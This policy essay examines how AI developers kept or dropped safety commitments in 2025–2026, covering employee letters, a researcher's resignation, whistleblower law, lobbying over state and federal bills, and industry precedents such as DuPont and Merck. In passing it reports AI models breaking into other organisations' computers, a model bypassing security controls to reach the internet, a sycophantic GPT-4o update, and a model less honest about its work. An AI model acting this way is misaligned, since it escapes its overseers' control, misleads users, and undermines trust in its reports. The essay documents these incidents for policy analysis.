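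The list had 1,134 names on 28 July, the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported the latest published figure, more than 1,300, on 9 September. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By the first evening, 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind had signed, according to a count reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That was about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable count of staff. The LinkedIn totals also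 include people in sales and administration, who may never have seen the letter. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down or ask the government to make them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause but wanted to have the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

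Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which makes it a weak test of dissent. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive and asking the company to give up nothing. Other employee letters have asked companies to turn down business. In 2018, Google's employees asked it to abandon Project Maven, and in February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

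The signatures are better evidence of what employees believe, though the letter's cautious wording makes even that hard to judge. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected that engineers would close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thinks the letter had to be vague to get so many prominent people to sign.

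Some of the personal comments went further. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for misaligned models, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, another AI developer, said the letter helped establish "common knowledge", meaning people know that others share their view. This could matter later, because employees are more likely to make a risky demand if they know that hundreds of colleagues agree.

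### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice was real but probably smaller than that of someone who gives up shares earned over years. Leaving without Anthropic shares did counter the suspicion that he was exaggerating AI's power in order to raise the company's value.

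He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was mostly making a prediction, not accusing Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, so outsiders can't check his warning the way they could check OpenAI's exit agreements.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Leike's resignation had drawn about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more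 than 10%, and said the company had no plan that was clearly on track for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The timing also helped, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Coxon called it "a substantial step" in an interview with George Stephanopoulos, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo points out that they agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote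 that slowing down did not mean halting training.

It is unclear how much Coxon influenced Amodei. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, and the break-ins had given him another reason to write. Coxon more clearly influenced the public debate. He agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

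People at OpenAI also spoke up while keeping their jobs. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", and two of its safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down, according to paddo. Coxon told ABC News that conversations about the big risks came up a couple of times a week, wherever people worked in the company. Employees who speak publicly may not be typical, so outsiders can't tell how common these worries are.

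Both companies had already responded to the break-ins by pausing some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Huamani. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra, Nolan reported. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in late November. Its employees' warnings may have contributed to the delay, but the break-ins had also given it reason to be more careful.

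### What the law protects

California's SB 53 is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. Any employee in the state could already report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, and the employer could not punish them for it. SB 53 made this protection more useful by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbidding them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. For example, an OpenAI employee who reasonably believed that the company had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex could report it to the state's attorney general.

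The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives more protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a covered employee sues and shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

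The law defines danger narrowly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that hundreds of deaths at different times might not count. An employee who feared that a chatbot was encouraging suicides might therefore have no protection unless the company was also breaking a law. Most of the harms in Gebru's paper would not qualify either.

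SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law. A lawsuit could cost the company more. LawAI expects whistleblowers to be able to claim damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects cases to be long and expensive.

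SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who warns the public. If Coxon had kept his job and posted the same messages, it would probably not have stopped Anthropic from dismissing him. He addressed the public instead of the authorities, and as someone who trained models, he might not have been an employee the law covers.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give workers nationwide more protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it would let workers take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026. A proposal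 before New York's council would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines their reports led to, which could compensate them for a lost career.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors and protects people who go public if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The EU planned to apply the directive to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

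### Staying or leaving

Employees who stay can see the models and influence decisions about them. Once someone leaves, their information soon becomes outdated, and the company may replace them with someone who cares less about harm. Hubinger and Marks showed that staff can sometimes criticise their own industry in public without resigning, at least at a company whose chief executive largely agrees with them.

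Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests a problem with this reasoning. He wrote that its staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". An employee who stays because a replacement would be worse makes the same argument about her job that the company makes about its place in the race. If everyone accepts it, no employees leave and no companies slow down. She may also own shares worth millions, which would give her a reason to find the argument convincing.

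The effect of leaving depends partly on the employee's work. A company slows down somewhat when it loses a researcher who makes models more capable, but losing a safety researcher may remove a safeguard without slowing it down. Coxon therefore had a better case for leaving than Leike, unless Leike was right that OpenAI was not giving his team what it needed to be useful. Leike could also leave in protest and continue his safety research at a competitor.

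Leaving to start a competitor carries a larger risk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and their company has since published safety research and refused some military uses of its models. It has also become one of OpenAI's strongest rivals, which makes it harder for either company to slow down alone.

Employees can also stay and agree in advance on what would make them leave together. OpenAI's staff had this kind of power in 2023 because the board believed hundreds of them would leave. No large group of employees at a leading developer is known to have made a similar threat over a specific safety rule, such as a promise not to release a model that has failed its tests.

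## Do developers support laws that would bind them?

Some developers do, although they have often asked for weaker versions first. Anthropic has backed more safety laws than its main rivals, but in October 2026 it was circulating a draft federal law that would have overridden state safety laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's strictest bill and have asked for federal rules to replace state ones. In September 2026 leaders of four top developers endorsed slower progress, but only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have delayed training that autumn.

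### Why a careful company should want a law

In the earlier example of a race to the bottom, both firms hurry and earn 6 each, though each would earn 10 if both were careful. Suppose a law fines any firm that hurries 5. Against a careful rival, a firm now earns 9 by hurrying, down from 14, and still earns 10 by being careful. Against a hurrying rival, it earns 1 by hurrying, down from 6, and still earns 3 by being careful. Both firms are therefore careful, neither pays the fine, and each earns 4 more than without the law.

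A company that says it would take more care if its rivals did should therefore want a law that binds them all, so outsiders can test its sincerity by looking at how it lobbies. They can learn more from opposition than from support, because even a firm that cared only about profit would gain from the law in this example. A firm that opposes the law seems to prefer the race, but it may just think the bill is badly written, so the changes it asks for matter too.

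According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### California and New York

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

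Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop from the bill a planned regulator and the state's power to penalise careless developers before any harm occurred. The lawmakers largely agreed, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these risks and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Newsom vetoed it that September.

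Anthropic's request weakened the most important part of the bill, because penalties after a catastrophe may not deter a company that couldn't pay for the damage.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. The leading developers had already promised to publish frameworks, so the bill required Anthropic to change little. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it would also have made California's rules only as strong as those substitutes.

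New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised it as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and bringing the text closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support.

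| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal law overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Critical at first, then supported the softer version | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules; later drafted a bill that overrode some |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought other ways to comply; no endorsement | Supported the softer version | Asked for it in 2025 |
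| Google | Opposed | No known endorsement | No known endorsement | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Belongs to an industry group that opposed it | Reportedly lobbied for a ten-year ban on state rules |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No known position | No known position | No known position |

Musk supported SB 1047 even though the bill would have covered xAI. But in 2025, xAI broke the clearest limit in its own safety framework.

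### Overriding the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws by barring states from enforcing them for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law. The company argued that Congress should pre-empt state laws only with federal rules that are at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their discussion draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The bill provides for independent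 audits and incident reporting.

Then, in October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it offered much less in return:

- Outside evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves.
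- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in federal court, and the judge would not defer to its view or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

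Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that met thresholds like SB 53's for deaths, injuries and damage. Developers could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

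Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary orders, because the government had forced it to shut off two models in June without publishing its evidence. A court hearing would protect against such orders, but Congress could require one without stopping states from acting and without letting evaluators certify themselves. Hashim does say the draft's rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

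Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some newer ideas, including Amodei's on slowing development. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite the pre-emption wording, which it called "not precise enough".

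Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had privately proposed less regulation in the leaked draft than its chief executive soon asked for in public, and outsiders learned of the proposal only through the leak. The technology trade association CCIA was still arguing for a single national rulebook in late November, after the industry had lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

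### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised it. One of them, The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

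OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode and The Midas Project denied that he funded them.

Kwon's explanation could justify asking about money from Musk, but it is a much less convincing reason to demand messages about a safety bill. Answering a subpoena also takes time and legal fees that a small nonprofit can barely spare, whatever the sender intends. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

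### Money in elections

Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one focused on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for a single national framework for AI. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife that year. OpenAI itself said it would not fund such groups. Meta set up its own super PACs and reportedly planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

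In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The donation was only about 0.14% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but it went towards electing people who might restrict the company.

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and who lost his primary in June.

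Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but candidates lose for many reasons besides AI.

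### Four rivals agree to slow down

Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way for companies to coordinate and verify a slowdown or pause in development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July, more than a thousand AI employees made a related request in "Pacing the Frontier". On 4 September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked developers to negotiate limits on their pace that third parties could check.

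Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on the morning of 12 September. Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though they did not all endorse the same thing.

| Leader | What he supported | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators inside companies, limits agreed with democratic governments, and talks with China | Democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China |
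| Musk | "Dario is right" | None, but he made no commitment either |
| Altman | Slower progress, the same kind of evaluators and a federal framework | Slowing must not mean stopping |
| Hassabis | The essay's general direction | The details "need working through" |

Amodei's condition could rule out much of the delay he wanted. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would help. But if American companies led China's by eight months, they could slow down by only that much unless China slowed too. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a Chinese government spokesperson called the warnings "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

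Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to limit their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wanted the US government to grant waivers. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing safety (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is too strict, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful rival. But the companies could take some steps without falling far behind, and it was reasonable to ask them to take those immediately.

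### What the companies did next

Anthropic has done the most on its own. Besides the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, it has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. Amodei also said Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of any lead Anthropic has. But White reports that the company had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, which doesn't fit the new approach.

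Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, so the law would apply before a public release.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. The incident would have given any company a reason to stop, so the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's, which Amodei said no incident had caused. OpenAI also promised to bring in evaluators. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed common rules,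 including shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A few months earlier, a group Brockman had helped to fund had opposed the sponsor of one such rule.

Google DeepMind and xAI are not known to have delayed any training in response to the September call. The day before Amodei's announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

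Outside evaluators' independence also depends on the terms they work under. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the arrangement remains voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish those terms.

### The regulatory-capture objection

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Critics suspect leading developers of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. If complying costs every company $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a firm earning $500 million but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

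The main bills mostly exempt small rivals, so they lend this suspicion little support. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could have afforded. SB 53 and the signed version of the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act also bases its requirements on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A company just above a threshold would still spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than the leaders would.

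Companies can also capture rules by making them too weak, which helps large developers without hurting small ones. Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence of this kind of capture, because it would have replaced state laws and made dangerous models hard to block.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a different worry, telling Amodei that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. Cohere competes with those companies, but the objection is sound because a common limit on the pace of progress could preserve the leading companies' current ranking and reduce what they have to spend to keep up with one another.

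But some speed limits would not favour the leader. Amodei wants developers to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that wait would restrain the leading company while others caught up. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that he has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason for governments to write the rules themselves and for companies to lobby openly, but it is a weak reason to have no rules. The industry's spending also counts against the idea that these laws mainly protect the largest companies. OpenAI's president would have had little commercial reason to fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor if the law would have shut out OpenAI's smaller rivals.

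## What separates the successes from the failures?

Cost and commercial interest explain the difference best. AI developers have usually kept commitments that didn't affect their main business and dropped those that threatened it. A few commitments survived although they did not help the business, one because state officials could enforce it and another perhaps because the company's leaders believed in it. There are too few AI cases to settle the question, so this section starts with older industries, where researchers have measured what thousands of factories did after their owners promised to improve.

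### The chemical industry's promise

Americans' opinion of chemical companies fell during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Each company set its own goals and graded its own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

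King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so a pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

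Members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have credited Responsible Care for a large drop in its own pollution even though companies outside the programme were doing at least as well. The study of AI companies' promises to the White House had no such comparison group.

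Members also reported higher emissions than other firms of their size and type when the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that some joined for protection, because membership works as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. They also consider that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. The programme may have helped in ways the study did not measure, such as preventing accidents.

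The American nuclear industry seems to have done better with its own association, which had fewer members, less competition among them and a powerful regulator behind it. The association twice passed its private assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can find out what a company is doing and punish it.

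The chemical industry later moved in that direction, and by 2002 it had added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping improve Responsible Care.

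Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment, which suggests that willingness matters too. Facilities with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Self-regulation was therefore least reliable at the facilities where the public most needed it, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

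Customers can sometimes monitor companies themselves. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how strictly to follow the standards based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. This works only for harms that customers notice and care about. A business that buys an AI model will soon complain if the model deletes its files, but it may never learn about the exhaust from the turbines that power the model.

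### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont said it would stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Anthropic's promise to pause was also conditional, and both companies kept the right to judge when their conditions were met.

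According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. It then stopped funding the work. Scientists had lowered their estimates of the damage to the ozone layer, and customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont broke with the rest of the industry and supported international limits. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

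DuPont kept its promise, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that it did so once that had become good business. CFCs earned thin profits because American producers had too much capacity. Forecasts put the price of the substitutes at five to ten times that of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs because otherwise hardly anyone would buy the substitutes.

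A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed money during the week of the 1988 decision. That could be true, since Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect decided two years earlier. Another DuPont manager was franker about the chemical business, telling the MIT Sloan Management Review that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" (*Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*). Smith (1998) notes that DuPont explained itself differently to different audiences, which makes its real strategy hard to determine.

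DuPont's conduct after 1988 is more informative, because protecting the ozone layer no longer fit its interests so neatly. The company planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont objected that no other replacement would be ready in time. Congress limited them anyway. DuPont may have been right, but a company trying to protect its new product would have made the same argument.

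### Merck's free medicine

In 1978 a scientist at the American drug company Merck suggested that ivermectin, which Merck was developing for livestock, might treat river blindness, a parasitic disease mostly found in sub-Saharan Africa. The patients were far too poor to buy the drug, but Merck tested it in people. In 1987 its chief executive, Roy Vagelos, promised to give away "as much as needed, for as long as needed", a promise still on Merck's website.

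Merck has kept that promise for decades. By 2022 the donation programme had approved 4.6 billion treatments, including 364 million in 2021, according to *The Mectizan Donation Program Celebrates 35 Years* (Lawrence, 2022). These totals include treatments for a second disease, lymphatic filariasis, which Merck added in 1998. A later chairman renewed the promise after the man who made it had left, according to *The case of ivermectin*, a 2001 paper by Merck's Jeffrey Sturchio.

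The cost of the promise is harder to estimate. *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions* values 2.7 billion treatments at $4 billion to $11 billion, depending on the assumed price. But Merck could not have sold the drug to these patients at either price, and its manufacturing costs, part of which tax relief may have covered, are secret. Merck's reputation also benefited. Guilbaud notes that *Fortune* magazine named it America's most admired business every year from 1987 to 1993, partly for the donation and partly for its rising profits. Collins (2004), in *Profitable gifts*, describes financial as well as moral debates inside the company.

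Merck had much less to gain than DuPont, and it acted without waiting for a law to create a market. But it did not have to give up a profitable product, and neither did DeepMind when it released its free database of protein structures. Competition posed little threat to either gift. The people who received Merck's drug had no money, so no rival could win them as paying customers. Other companies eventually joined in, and by 2012 a joint declaration had led 13 companies to make or expand promises covering 17 medicines, according to *Implications of global health funding patterns for implementation* (2026).

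### Three reasons to do good

Economists offer three explanations for why companies act responsibly when no law requires it. Each implies something different about how long the good behaviour will last.

| Explanation | How it works | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term profit | Care now avoids lawsuits, boycotts or strict regulation later | When care stops paying |
| Other people's wishes | Customers, staff or investors accept a worse deal so that the company can do good for them | When they lose interest or can't see the results |
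| Managers' own wishes | Leaders spend the company's money on causes they believe in | When they change their minds or lose control |

Long-term profit fits DuPont well. Merck's donation fits all three to some extent, since it pleased employees, improved the company's image and began with scientists and executives who wanted to help. Staff who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsibility may be an example of the second.

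Only the third explanation clearly involves spending shareholders' money against their wishes, and critics on both the right and left object to it. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should give to charity with their own money. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues that companies should not take over decisions that belong to elected governments. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic's limits on military use. This kind of good behaviour is also the most exposed to amoral drift, because investors who disapprove have a reason to replace the managers.

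### Pairs of AI decisions

Comparing two similar decisions can rule out some explanations, as long as the decisions differ in few other ways.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms. It had the same leaders, staff, investors and legal structure on both days, so none of these alone can explain the difference. Keeping the promise might have meant stopping work on its main products for years. The Pentagon contract was worth at most 0.7% of its annual revenue, although the government was threatening much larger losses. Rivals' conduct also mattered more to the pause, because Anthropic believed that pausing alone would achieve nothing, whereas refusing to let Claude run autonomous weapons at least keeps Claude out of them. The two decisions support both cost and rivals' conduct as explanations, but can't separate them.

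In May 2024, reporters exposed both OpenAI's threat to former employees' shares and its broken promise of computing power for a safety team. OpenAI withdrew the threat within days, at almost no cost. It did not announce that it would make up the missing computing power, which its product teams also wanted. Exposure was therefore not enough when the remedy was expensive. Employees' bargaining power may also have helped to end the threat.

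**Two text watermarks.** Google watermarked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI held back a similar tool after surveying its users. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks that expected losses decide such cases, because the companies asked different questions. Google tested whether people liked watermarked answers as much as unwatermarked ones, while OpenAI asked how they would feel about a watermark they knew about. Google's users might have answered OpenAI's question the same way. Google also depended much less on its chatbot for revenue, so losing some users would have hurt it less.

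Under the same chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later. In 2025 the test results were favourable and the only warnings were testers' impressions, which OpenAI overruled. In 2026 the tests showed that the model was less honest about its work. Measuring a problem before release may therefore make it harder to ignore. But other differences could also explain the change. Customers had seemed to like the flattery, while few would want an assistant that goes beyond its instructions, and by 2026 OpenAI faced lawsuits, a new state law and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

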